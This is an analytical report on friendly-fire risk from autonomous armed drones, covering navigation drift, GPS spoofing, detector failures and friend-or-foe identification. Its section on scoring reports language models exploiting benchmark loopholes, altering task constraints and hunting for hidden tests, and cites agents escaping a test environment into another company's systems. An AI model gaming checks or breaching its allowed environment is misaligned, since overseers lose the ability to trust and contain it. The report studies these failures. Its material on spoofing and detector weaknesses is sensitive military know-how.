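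In a demonstration by the American start-up Scout AI, an off-road vehicle drove to a waypoint and launched drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck. TechSpot reports that the AI agents on the machines issued their own sub-commands, and that no human intervened in real time. The company's Fury software uses a vision-language-action model, which turns video and a written instruction into commands for a machine.

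Such a language model is closer to Hamilton's drone in that it could connect an operator's refusal with a failed mission. It was trained on a lot of text about operators, orders and radio masts, so it could make this connection without ever having killed a simulated operator. It might also be able to attack the operator if the instructions it issues can send an armed drone to any coordinates. A model that only translates orders has far less opportunity to do so, although it can still garble them.

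Systems trained by scoring them on the targets they destroy are harder to find. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* explains that developers make vision-language-action models by further training a vision-language model on recorded instructions, matched with video and data from the robot. This teaches the model to imitate the recordings. However, developers commonly use reinforcement learning on the language models these systems are built from, and habits from that training could carry over.

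GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* finds that large models are also too slow for many fast drone tasks and have not yet been shown to be reliable under changing conditions. It estimates that systems as capable as today's best won't fit on board most drones for at least one to three years. Until then, the most capable models will probably have to direct drones remotely, over links that an enemy can jam. If the link fails, the drone has only its smaller onboard software, which has the ordinary problems of detectors and position estimates.

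### How often trained systems exploit their scores

Hamilton's general point about scoring has much better support than his story. Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated instead of doing the intended job, and researchers have measured it many times in language models. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks they could complete honestly or by exploiting a loophole. Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models also completed more than 86 percent of the tasks, so a model did not need to cheat to do well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints, especially in harder versions. This is the nearest parallel to a drone that removes its operator, although the constraints were only lines in a computer file.

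Reinforcement learning may be part of the cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, compares the 13.9 percent with a rate of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a related model trained without the same reinforcement learning. The survey treats the difference as only suggestive because it comes from one family of models and one set of tasks.

*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) tested newer coding models on hard problems they had not seen before, in an environment built to keep the answers out of reach. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, some recovered deleted data, and some searched the file system for hidden tests. The researchers think the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, and kept trying it when the answers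 were not available. The researchers did not test OpenAI's GPT models, which did not work with their software.

Such behaviour can also affect systems outside a test. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, two experimental OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and broke into another company's systems.

These percentages are of little use for estimating how often a drone would attack its operator. A coding model works among many files and can easily try a forbidden one, whereas a detector that draws boxes around trucks has no comparable choice of actions. Rates do not transfer well even between computer games. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to exploit one kind did not predict its behaviour with another. Drone designers still have reason to expect that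 a system trained heavily to maximise a flawed score will tend to exploit the flaw.

A more mundane flaw could make a drone fire on its own side. Suppose a developer trains the decision to fire by giving one point for hitting an enemy vehicle and deducting *w* points for hitting a friendly one. If the chance that a vehicle is an enemy is *p*, firing gains points on average when *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). With a deduction of nine points, the drone should fire only when it is more than 90 percent sure. With a deduction of one point, the threshold falls to 50 percent, and with no deduction the drone gains points on average by firing at any vehicle that might be an enemy. If the simulation contains no friendly vehicles, the deduction never applies, however large it is, and the drone learns to fire at everything without needing any concept of an operator.

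### When the rule is right and the situation is wrong

Many failures occur without a flawed score, when the software follows a rule that works well in the situation its designers had in mind but that situation has changed. For example, a rule to attack any truck in a search area fails once friendly trucks drive in. The same kind of failure occurred in June 2025, when a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat pulling it.

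People often define the situation a drone acts in as well as the rule it follows. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map that a human had drawn.

Investigators could tell the two kinds of failure apart by replaying the flight in simulation with an operator who never refuses a target. The drone in Hamilton's story would then leave the operator alone, because killing him would not raise its score. A drone that mistook its operator's truck for an enemy vehicle would attack it again. Changing how the drone is scored would help with the first failure, but the second requires a better way to recognise friendly vehicles, or a narrower limit on where and when the drone may search.

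## Experiments on navigation without satellite signals

A geofence protects friendly soldiers only if the drone's position estimate is roughly right. When jamming or spoofing makes satellite fixes useless, a drone can find its position in four other ways. Inertial dead reckoning and visual odometry add up its movements from a known starting point, so small errors accumulate. Image matching and terrain matching compare the ground below with a stored map. Their errors do not build up with distance, but a single false match can shift the estimate by a kilometre or more.

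### How the errors grow

Inertial sensors work in darkness, smoke and snow, but without correction the position error grows quickly. A constant acceleration error makes it grow with the square of time. A constant error in measured rotation makes it grow with the cube, because the autopilot's estimate of which way is down gradually drifts and part of gravity is counted as sideways acceleration. If the gyroscope is off by ω radians per second, the position error after *t* seconds is about *g*ω*t*³/6, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. An error of 10 degrees per hour gives 17 metres after one minute and 17 kilometres after ten.

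Autopilots usually limit inertial drift by correcting their tilt estimates in steady flight, but vibration and sharp turns interfere with the correction. Stone, Petersen and Peterson (2026), in *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight*, replayed the log of a 4-kilometre flight with many abrupt turns. Their navigation software ended up 150 metres off when it used raw inertial data, and 31 metres off when it first filtered out the vibration.

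Drones often take their heading from a compass. A heading error of 1 degree puts a drone 87 metres off course after 5 kilometres. Buildings and reinforced concrete can cause much larger errors. In *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025) found compass errors of up to 30 degrees at a German airbase. (GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation systems such as GPS.) A 30-degree error left uncorrected for a kilometre would put the drone 500 metres to one side.

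In visual odometry, software tracks corners and other distinctive points from one camera frame to the next and calculates how the camera must have moved. The error grows roughly with distance, so a drift of 2 percent puts the position estimate off by 100 metres after 5 kilometres. Scale is hard to determine with a single camera, because a short flight over small, near objects can look the same as a long flight over large, distant ones. A laser rangefinder or inertial sensors can provide the missing scale.

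The table shows how far three constant, uncorrected errors would displace a drone flying straight at 25 metres per second.

| Source of error | After 1 km | After 5 km | After 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² | 8 m | 200 m | 3.2 km |
| Heading error of 1 degree | 17 m | 87 m | 349 m |
| Visual drift of 2 percent | 20 m | 100 m | 400 m |

Visual odometry can also fail abruptly when the camera has nothing to track. Ordinary cameras see too little at night and cannot see through smoke. Thermal cameras work in both conditions, but Stone and colleagues note that these work poorly over snow and wet ground, where everything has nearly the same temperature. Their thermal camera also stops sending usable pictures for a quarter of a second to a second each time it recalibrates. At 30 metres per second, the drone covers 7.5 to 30 metres in that time.

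Image matching, which Ukrainian long-range drones already use, works poorly over fields and forests because one field or forest looks much like another. *SASGeo* (2026), a proposal for a more cautious matching system, lists altitude, season, light and the age of the map among the things that make the same place look different. Matching is also harder at low altitude, because a slanted view of a house shows walls that a satellite picture does not.

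Terrain matching uses heights instead of pictures. The classic system, TERCOM, compares radar measurements of the ground with a stored elevation map. It was used in aircraft and missiles long before small drones. It needs no daylight, but it has almost nothing to match over flat ground. According to Stone and colleagues, it also fails at low altitude, where a drone sees too narrow a strip of ground and the terrain changes too quickly for the map's resolution. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025) warns that missing elevation data, undetected peaks and misaligned maps can lead to hazardous behaviour.

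These errors matter most when a drone starts searching just beyond its own side's positions. Suppose a geofenced attack area begins 150 metres in front of a friendly trench, and the drone takes off 5 kilometres behind that boundary. If its odometry overstates the distance flown by 2 percent, the drone starts searching about 100 metres too early, 50 metres in front of the trench. If it takes off 20 kilometres behind the boundary, it starts searching about 240 metres behind the trench, among its own troops. Sideways errors matter where the front line bends or a neighbouring unit holds a position further forward.

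The geofence software must also calculate where each target is, because a camera inside the attack area can see vehicles outside it. It calculates the target's position from the drone's position and the direction of the camera, so any error in the drone's position carries over to the target's.

### False satellite signals at White Sands

The best-known demonstration of spoofing against a drone took place on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited a University of Texas team to test false GPS signals on a drone that the team supplied. The drone, an $80,000 Hornet Mini helicopter of a type that police forces used, combined GPS with an altimeter, a compass and inertial sensors. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that it hovered about 60 feet above the ground, 620 metres from the transmitter.

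The false signals led the drone's software to calculate that it was rising, so the autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot took manual control just before it hit the ground, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account from WNCG, the university's wireless research group. A fully autonomous drone would have no safety pilot. In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014), Kerns, Shepard and colleagues describe a field test in which unrecoverable navigation errors made the drone crash. They also conclude that a spoofed drone could fly far from its planned route "without raising alarms".

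The altimeter did not protect the Hornet Mini. Its software took direct height measurements only from the altimeter, but it also used GPS speed to predict height, so the false speed still affected the height estimate. An extra sensor may therefore help little if the software blends its data with the satellite data without checking one against the other.

The trial involved only one model of drone, which hovered in place and used unencrypted civilian GPS signals. Shepard and colleagues say that it is not difficult for a spoofer to crash a drone, but that it is difficult to control one precisely. They describe the drone as in its standard configuration, but its manufacturer said that it had a mode for flying without GPS that was turned off for the test, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012). The trial therefore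 provides little evidence about drones that can detect false signals and stop using them.

### What recent flights measured

The best recent results come from systems that combine several sensors. Stone and colleagues flew a quadcopter at 30 metres per second with a thermal camera, inertial sensors, a laser rangefinder, a barometer and a compass. The onboard computer steered by its own position estimate, and GPS served only to check it. After 3.1 kilometres the estimate was 31.5 metres off, or 1 percent of the distance, and the typical error along the way was 19 metres. The drone flew in a box pattern, which may have reduced the final error, because a constant heading error largely cancels out on a course that ends where it began. This was a single flight, so it gives no failure rate.

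A contest run by SPRIN-D, a German government innovation agency, gives a better idea of how often such systems fail. Drones had to fly a 9-kilometre course at an airbase in Bavaria, below 25 metres and without satellite navigation. Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously, and two of those drifted too far to reach more than two waypoints. Werner and colleagues, who won, say that the main difficulty was getting reliable odometry at all. Some teams tried to match camera pictures to satellite images, but this was highly unreliable so close to the ground.

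The winning drone used a laser scanner to map the heights of nearby trees and buildings, and compared them with a public elevation map. It made six flights of between 0.9 and 1.4 kilometres. Typical errors with odometry and compass alone ranged from 8 to 53 metres, depending on the flight, and map matching reduced them to between 6 and 11 metres. The largest improvement, from 53 metres to 7, came over forest. Map matching increased the error by a metre or two in two flights, but the team had reconstructed the true route by hand, with an uncertainty of up to 5 metres. None of the flights covered the full course, because they ended with battery, hardware or software problems rather than drift.

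Over open fields the drone found few tall objects to match and relied mostly on odometry. This is a serious weakness for a weapon in southern or eastern Ukraine, where much of the land is flat and open. But when the team deliberately gave the system a starting position 32 metres off in a test flight before the contest, it reduced the error to about 4 metres once trees came into view.

*Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) describes software that locates a drone by comparing the shapes and arrangement of the buildings below it with a public map. Terlizzi and Fathian tested it on recordings of seven flights around Denver, which covered 0.4 to 3.2 kilometres at heights of about 100 metres. The software found the right place on all seven flights when it searched an area of 254 square kilometres, and on five when it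 searched 452 square kilometres. When it succeeded, its final error was between 4 and 41 metres.

With the smallest of the three search areas, 113 square kilometres, the software needed an average of 49 selected frames to find the right location, which could take up to four minutes of flight. On the one flight over snow, it found the right location but temporarily lost it because it mistook patches of snow for buildings. If an armed drone had started searching for targets while the software had the wrong location, its geofence would have been in the wrong place.

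Navigation by camera alone is much less accurate over long distances. *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* (Spagnolo, Dobrevski and Skočaj, 2026) tested five programs that build a map from video while calculating the camera's path. On five short flights with a consumer drone, the best program had an average error of 0.5 percent of the distance flown. On helicopter flights of 28.5 and 37.4 kilometres over mostly rural land, none produced a usable track, and even the lowest error was more than a kilometre.

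These figures also understate the error a drone would have in flight. Before measuring the error, the researchers moved, rotated and scaled each calculated path to fit the true one as closely as possible. That makes sense for comparing the shapes of paths, but it removes any constant error in heading or scale. A drone has no true path to fit its estimate to, so those errors would remain in full.

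### When shelling has changed the map

A map that was accurate when it was made can be misleading a month later. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (Gao, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured in simulation how outdated maps affect navigation. The drone started at an unknown position and had to reach a known goal by comparing aerial pictures with an older map. In one set of tests, the pictures and the map were typically about three years apart. In the other, a natural disaster had destroyed buildings after the map was made. The second set is a reasonable stand-in for shelled towns, though perhaps less so for cratered fields.

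One system relied on a single position estimate. It reached the goal in 51 percent of the tests with ordinary changes but only 8 percent of those with disaster damage. Where buildings had disappeared, it found false matches and planned a route from the wrong place. The other system tracked thousands of possible positions and weighted each by how well the pictures fitted it. Its success rate fell from 91 percent with ordinary changes to 60 percent with disaster damage.

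The researchers also show why looking at more ground does not always help. On average, each picture favours the true position over a given false one by

*D* = Δ − δ,

where Δ measures how badly the map at the false position explains the picture, and δ measures how badly the map at the true position explains it. If *D* is positive, the false position loses weight as the pictures add up. If shelling has changed the ground so much that δ is larger than Δ, the false position gains weight on average. For example, the map may show a village at the drone's true position while the camera shows bare earth and rubble, which looks more like a ploughed field 2 kilometres away. If *D* is negative everywhere within reach, no detour can correct the error, because the map lacks the necessary information.

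Real drones might navigate better than the simulated one, which could not use inertial sensors to estimate its movement as a real drone normally would. But they might also do worse, because the simulation used pictures from satellites and aircraft, without the tilt and blur of a small drone's camera. Like many studies in this field, the simulation did not include tests on changed ground. *SatFix* (2026), which presents another way of matching drone pictures to satellite maps, lists old maps and seasonal changes among the conditions that remain to be tested.

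### Why a wrong position can go undetected

A navigation system cannot measure its own position error, because it would need the true position to do so. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* that it can only estimate the likely size of the error, using assumptions about its sensors. If those assumptions leave out a type of fault, the software can report a small uncertainty for a position that is a kilometre off. Spagnolo and colleagues found that calculated paths often became increasingly distorted while the software continued to track the ground without interruption, so there was no obvious moment of failure to trigger a warning.

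Comparing sensors can reveal some of these errors. If the satellite receiver shows that the drone has moved 400 metres sideways in ten seconds, but the inertial sensors measured no turn or sideways acceleration, one of them must be wrong. A gradual false drift is harder to detect, since inertial sensors drift too. With only two sensors, the software cannot tell which one to reject. A third would allow a majority vote, but smoke could prevent this by disabling both visual odometry and image matching, which use the same camera.

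Such checks also have a mathematical limit. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) studies a camera that finds an aircraft's position from the corners of a runway, and adapts a check that aviation already uses for satellite signals. Four corners give eight image coordinates. Six are needed to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation, which leaves two for checking. If no single viewpoint fits all eight, the software has probably misplaced a corner. But if the errors happen to match the view from another place, they pass the check and can shift the calculated position by any amount. The method can put a limit on the undetected error only by assuming that certain combinations of faults are very rare.

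False alarms are the other problem. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) considers false signals that shift a whole swarm by the same amount, so the distances between the drones still look right. A monitor could detect this by comparing each drone's satellite position with the position its other sensors predicted, but it also raised a false alarm in one of ten simulated runs without spoofing. Ten runs are too few for a reliable rate. But if the rate were 10 percent, an army that launched 1,000 drones would lose about 100 of them to needless aborts, and its crews might well switch the monitor off.

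A receiver can also check the satellite signal itself for signs of interference. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) tests this on real jamming and false signals at Norway's annual Jammertest. Such a monitor can signal the autopilot to stop using satellite positions, but the drone is then subject to the errors of the other methods. *SASGeo* proposes that map-matching software withhold doubtful matches. The paper has so far tested only part of this idea, on synthetic data.

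The result of any position check has to lead to an action. Civil aviation sets an alert limit, which is the largest acceptable position error, and a maximum time for a warning to reach the pilot. For an armed drone near friendly troops, the alert limit could be the distance between the attack area and the nearest friendly position. A drone flying at 25 metres per second travels 250 metres before a warning that takes ten seconds arrives. Without a link, the drone cannot warn an operator, so its software would have to disarm it and then choose among the usual lost-link behaviours.

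### How wide a buffer would have to be

The simplest remedy is to leave more space between the attack area and friendly troops. Suppose the drone's position error in the direction of those troops follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percent of the distance flown. To keep the chance of crossing it to one in 1,000, the buffer must be 3.1 standard deviations wide, or about 310 metres after 5 kilometres of flight and 1.2 kilometres after 20. A buffer that widens with the distance flown since the last reliable position fix would therefore make more sense than a fixed one.

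How much of the attack area remains usable depends on where friendly units are. If they are all on one side of a 1-kilometre-square area, a 300-metre buffer inside that edge leaves 70 percent of the area. If they are on all four sides, the same buffer along every edge leaves a square of 400 by 400 metres, or 16 percent.

A buffer designed for gradual drift gives much less protection against false map matches. If one flight in 100 accepts a false match that shifts its estimated position by a kilometre in a random direction, about 40 percent of those errors will carry the drone more than 300 metres towards its own side. That adds a risk of about four in 1,000, four times the risk the buffer was meant to allow. Widening the buffer to 500 metres would reduce this only to about 3.3 in 1,000. Rejecting doubtful matches and combining the buffer with a timer, which works even when the position is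 wrong, would probably be better.

### How a front line differs from a test field

Ukrainian and Russian drones fly at night, in winter and through smoke, over shelled ground. Terlizzi and Fathian flew near midday over intact American suburbs, mostly in fair weather, and they say their method becomes less reliable when buildings are missing from the map. Shelling would also disturb the pattern of buildings, by destroying ones that are on the map. The SPRIN-D contest was harsher, with strong wind and artificial smoke, but the drones were not under fire.

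The test systems also had better equipment than most drones in the war. Three of the five programs that Spagnolo and colleagues tested needed too much computing power to run in real time on a small onboard computer. The winning SPRIN-D drone carried a laser scanner, two cameras and a small desktop computer, which would be hard to justify on a cheap quadcopter that flies once.

Small samples are another reason for caution. A system that fails on 35 percent of flights would still achieve seven successes in seven flights about one time in 20. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 with the usual 95 percent confidence, an army would need about 3,000 flights in a row without a failure, in conditions like those of real missions.

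Drones fly often in combat, but those flights yield few measurements. All these experiments needed an independent record of the drone's true route, usually from GPS, which jamming blocks in combat. A one-way drone also destroys its own data when it explodes. If it hits a friendly vehicle, investigators may be unable to tell whether the drone was in the wrong place or mistook the vehicle for an enemy one. They would have a better chance if the drone were reusable and brought its recordings back, or if a second drone filmed the attack.

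## Experiments on telling friend from foe

Even a drone with an accurate position estimate can attack its own side if its software mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one. Most object detectors only identify the object as a truck. The software has to rely on something else to determine which side the truck belongs to, such as a map, a radio reply or an assumption that everything in the search area is hostile.

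### From a picture to a labelled box

A camera frame reaches the detector as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. The first layers of the neural network respond to simple patterns such as edges and corners, and later layers combine these into larger shapes such as wheels and gun barrels. The network learns these shapes during training rather than from rules written by people. It draws boxes on pictures that people have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the network a little each time to bring its boxes and labels closer to theirs. In use, many networks produce several overlapping boxes for one object, and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

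For each box, the network calculates a raw score *z* for every class on its list. A common way to turn raw scores into confidence scores is the softmax function, in which the confidence in class *i* is

exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Raw scores of 4 for truck, 2 for car and 1 for tank give confidences of about 84, 11 and 4 percent. Because the scores always add up to 100 percent, apart from rounding, they look like probabilities. But *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that nothing in this calculation guarantees that a network is right 84 percent of the time when its score is 84 percent. A tractor could also score 84 percent as a truck if the list has no class for tractors.

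### Why "enemy" is harder to learn than "truck"

A detector can learn to recognize trucks from pictures because nearly all trucks have wheels, a cab and a load bed, whichever army drives them. But whether a truck is an enemy depends on who is inside, and the picture may contain no sign of that.

An unbalanced set of training pictures can hide this problem. Suppose that both armies use the same model of tank, and that 95 percent of the tanks in the training pictures are Russian. A network that has to choose between "Russian" and "Ukrainian" will learn to label every such tank Russian, with about 95 percent confidence. It will be right 95 percent of the time on pictures with the same mix of tanks, which looks like a good result, but over a Ukrainian tank battalion it will be wrong every time, with the same confidence. A larger network would not help, because the pictures do not show which army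 a tank belongs to.

Armies paint markings on vehicles and put coloured tape on uniforms, but mud, distance and darkness can hide them. A thermal camera mostly shows differences in heat, so colours largely disappear.

People are at least as hard to identify as vehicles. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically. One of its staff told the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that the company has not enabled automatic firing, because soldiers on the two sides may wear the same uniform. It could do so, but wants more experience from ground forces first. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that software had labelled a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but Bondar said that such errors persuaded the military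 to leave the final decision to a person.

Some developers think they can solve this. Forces News' *Ukraine trains army of robot drones to identify Russian troops* cites a report by the journalist David Kirichenko that Ukraine is teaching drones to recognise Russian soldiers by their uniforms and the way they move. This could work where the two sides' uniforms differ and the enemy does not imitate friendly ones. But in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, a Ukrainian drone pilot says that Russian troops wearing Ukrainian uniforms attacked his brigade's positions. An army that responded by letting its drones attack people in its own uniform would put its own soldiers at risk. An expert interviewed by RFE/RL said that manufacturers often describe their software as good at recognising friendly forces and civilians, but that anecdotal evidence shows it sometimes fails.

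In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, judged that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets on their own. Russian drones have since begun to select targets without an operator, but a drone can select a truck without evidence of which side it belongs to.

### When the pictures change

In experiments on distribution shift, researchers train a detector on one kind of picture and test it on another. They usually report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses objects, mislabels them, places its boxes badly or reports objects that are not there. It is not the percentage of vehicles that the detector gets right.

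The most relevant experiment for drones used the easiest detection task, with "vehicle" as the only class. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector on infrared pictures from three collections. Drones had taken most of the pictures from heights of 40 to 120 metres. The detector scored 63.3 on new pictures from the same collections and 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint. On a fifth, which drones had filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up, it scored 25.6. An attack drone that searches from 100 metres and then dives passes through both height ranges within seconds.

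Distance had an even larger effect on a detector that had to name the type of vehicle. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) used US Army infrared videos of four vehicles in a desert, filmed from the ground by day and night. They trained their model on 8,064 pictures taken from 1 to 2.5 kilometres away. It scored 99.6 on other pictures from those distances, but only 37.7 at 3 kilometres. At 3 kilometres, it was right about 70 percent of the time when it labelled something a T-72 tank, and 28 percent of the time when it labelled something a pickup truck. The 99.6 is probably too high, because the training and test pictures from 1 to 2.5 kilometres seem to have come from the same one-minute videos, so many of them must have been almost identical.

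Camouflage makes similar vehicles harder to tell apart. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mAP score fell from 86.6 on 190 pictures without camouflage to 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles. The camouflaged vehicles were mostly shown close up from the ground and remained clearly visible, so the main difficulty was identifying their type. They included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, which Ukraine operates. Confusing these two tanks could therefore lead a drone to mistake one side for the other, although the mAP score does not show how often the detector confused them.

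| Experiment | What changed | Test pictures after the change | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eker and colleagues | New collection, similar viewpoint | Part of a set of 2,279 | 63.3 | 50.8 |
| Eker and colleagues | New collection, much lower flight | 549 | 63.3 | 25.6 |
| Safdar and colleagues | Distance of 3 km instead of 1 to 2.5 km | 2,880 | 99.6 | 37.7 |
| Stein and colleagues | Camouflage | 303 | 86.6 | 56.8 |

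The drops in score are more informative than the scores, because Safdar and colleagues accepted less precise boxes than the other two teams. None of the three experiments included damaged vehicles, although a missing turret or improvised armour can also change a vehicle's outline.

*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) found that image datasets for detecting drones also often lack bad weather and seasonal changes. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) aims to provide similar variety in images taken from drones, using a simulated city in dust, fog, rain, snow and falling leaves.

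The risk of friendly fire depends on whether a detector fails by missing vehicles or by reporting false ones. A drone that fails to detect a friendly truck will not attack it. In an experiment described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a detector trained on one collection of street scenes and tested on another failed mostly by missing objects. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found both kinds of failure in software that looks for drones in thermal images. The detectors missed more than half of the drones even on familiar data. On one test set, the share of false detections was 3 percent for a detector trained on similar images and 76 percent for detectors trained on other collections. A detector's score can therefore fall because it reports more false objects, not only because it misses more real ones.

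Retraining recovers much of the loss. When Eker and colleagues added 1,028 real infrared pictures from the low flights to the training data, the score on those flights rose from 25.6 to 52.3. Stein and colleagues raised the score on real camouflage from 56.8 to 69.9 by using an image generator to add artificial camouflage to their training pictures. Ukrainian developers already retrain their detectors on new combat footage, according to CSIS. The makers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft by sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type, and until the software is updated, it relies on what it learned from older types.

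Combat footage probably contains many more enemy vehicles than friendly ones, because armies point their attack drones at the enemy. An army could correct this imbalance cheaply by flying its drones over its own vehicles in different seasons and adding those pictures to the training set. It would have to do the same for allied vehicles, and repeat the flights whenever a unit changed its markings.

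### What a confidence score is worth

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, about 80 percent of the predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). According to the same survey, calibration often breaks down under distribution shift and is difficult to restore without labelled examples from the new conditions.

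*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on handwritten and printed digits. For a network trained on two collections, the gap averaged about 1.5 percentage points on familiar data and 16.2 points on a third collection. Images of digits are very different from images of tanks, so the size of the gap may not carry over. But if a drone's detector were overconfident by 16 points, a label with a confidence of 90 percent would be right only 74 percent of the time. A rule to fire only above 90 percent confidence would then permit many attacks that its designers meant to forbid.

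Recalibration adjusts a detector's confidence scores without improving the detector itself. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a test on foggy street scenes in which recalibration brought the scores closer to the detector's actual accuracy, but fog still made it worse at locating objects. The paper also notes that developers commonly choose the confidence threshold using familiar images, so the threshold does not guarantee any particular error rate in fog.

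Software could instead stop the drone from attacking when a check finds that the pictures have become unfamiliar, but unfamiliar pictures do not always cause mistakes. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested this on radar pictures of vehicles. Depending on the model and the setting, the check marked between 45 and 94 percent of one set of 1,345 pictures as unusual, yet the models on average classified them very well. A drone that held fire whenever this check raised an alarm would return from many missions without attacking. Such checks also take time, and a drone close to its target has only seconds. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge them by their speed as well as their accuracy.

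### How a position error changes the odds

A detector can become dangerous without any change in how well it recognises vehicles. Suppose that *E* enemy and *F* friendly vehicles are in view, and that the detector flags a fraction *e* of the enemy vehicles and a fraction *f* of the friendly ones as targets. The friendly share of the expected flags is

*fF* / (*eE* + *fF*).

A hypothetical detector flags 90 percent of enemy vehicles and 2 percent of friendly ones. The area its crew meant it to search contains 10 enemy vehicles, and a friendly vehicle strays in on one flight out of five, an average of 0.2 per flight. The detector would therefore average 9 correct flags and 0.004 wrong ones per flight, so about 0.04 percent of its flags would fall on friendly vehicles.

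If drift or a false satellite signal carries the drone over its own side's positions, where there are 20 friendly vehicles and one enemy vehicle, the detector will flag an average of 0.9 enemy and 0.4 friendly vehicles. This means 31 percent of its flags will be on friendly vehicles. That share is about 700 times higher than before, even though the detector is just as accurate.

| Illustrative case | Enemy vehicles | Friendly vehicles | Friendly vehicles flagged | Friendly share of expected flags |
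|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended area | 10 | 0.2 expected | 2% | 0.04% |
| Wrong area | 1 | 20 | 2% | 31% |
| Wrong area, worse detector | 1 | 20 | 10% | 69% |
| Wrong area, better detector | 1 | 20 | 0.2% | 4% |

The friendly share differs from the chance of an accident on a single flight. If errors on different vehicles are independent, the detector in the wrong area has a 33 percent chance of flagging at least one of the 20 friendly vehicles. In practice, the errors may well coincide, so a column of 20 identical trucks could produce either no false flags or 20.

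The example also assumes that 2 percent is the error rate for a whole flight past a vehicle. If it were the rate for each video frame, a drone that watched a truck for ten seconds at 30 frames a second would have 300 chances to make the mistake. Software can reduce this danger by acting only when the label persists over many frames. That removes brief errors caused by a shadow or a blurred frame, but it does little to protect a friendly tank that looks like an enemy one from every angle.

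The calculation shows why a confidence score can also be wrong when the pictures look familiar. A developer could correctly calibrate the scores for the intended area, where a flagged vehicle is almost certainly an enemy, but in the wrong area the same flag is right only 69 percent of the time. The software cannot correct for the different mix of vehicles unless it detects that the drone is in the wrong place.

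### Why friendly units may not answer

In cooperative identification, friendly units identify themselves, so nobody has to infer their side from their appearance. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems send a query, and friendly units reply. A beacon, such as a flashing infrared light, sends its signal without waiting for a query. Units can also report their positions to a shared digital map, which a drone can check before it attacks.

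Small drones long lacked such equipment. *Moscow, Kyiv Shooting Down Own Drones over Ukraine* (2023) reported that the Russian and Ukrainian armies were increasingly relying on anti-drone systems with no built-in way to tell friend from foe. Ukraine then introduced UA DroneID, which displays friendly drones on the army's digital maps in real time. Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe* reports that before this, units often coordinated flights in chat groups, and up to half of the Ukrainian drones brought down were lost to their own side's jammers, air defences and interceptors. Aerorozvidka, one of the two developers, said such losses fell by about 90 percent. If friendly fire had caused half of all losses and losses to the enemy stayed the same, its share would have fallen to about 9 percent. The figures come from a developer and do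 not separate the effect of the equipment from that of better coordination.

UA DroneID protects drones from soldiers, but soldiers also need protection from fully autonomous attack drones. Such a drone would need the locations of friendly soldiers and vehicles, and few soldiers carry a device that could transmit theirs. A Ukrainian consultant showed the BBC a Russian drone that neither sent nor received signals. It could not be jammed, but it also could not receive an updated map or signal a truck to check whether the truck was friendly.

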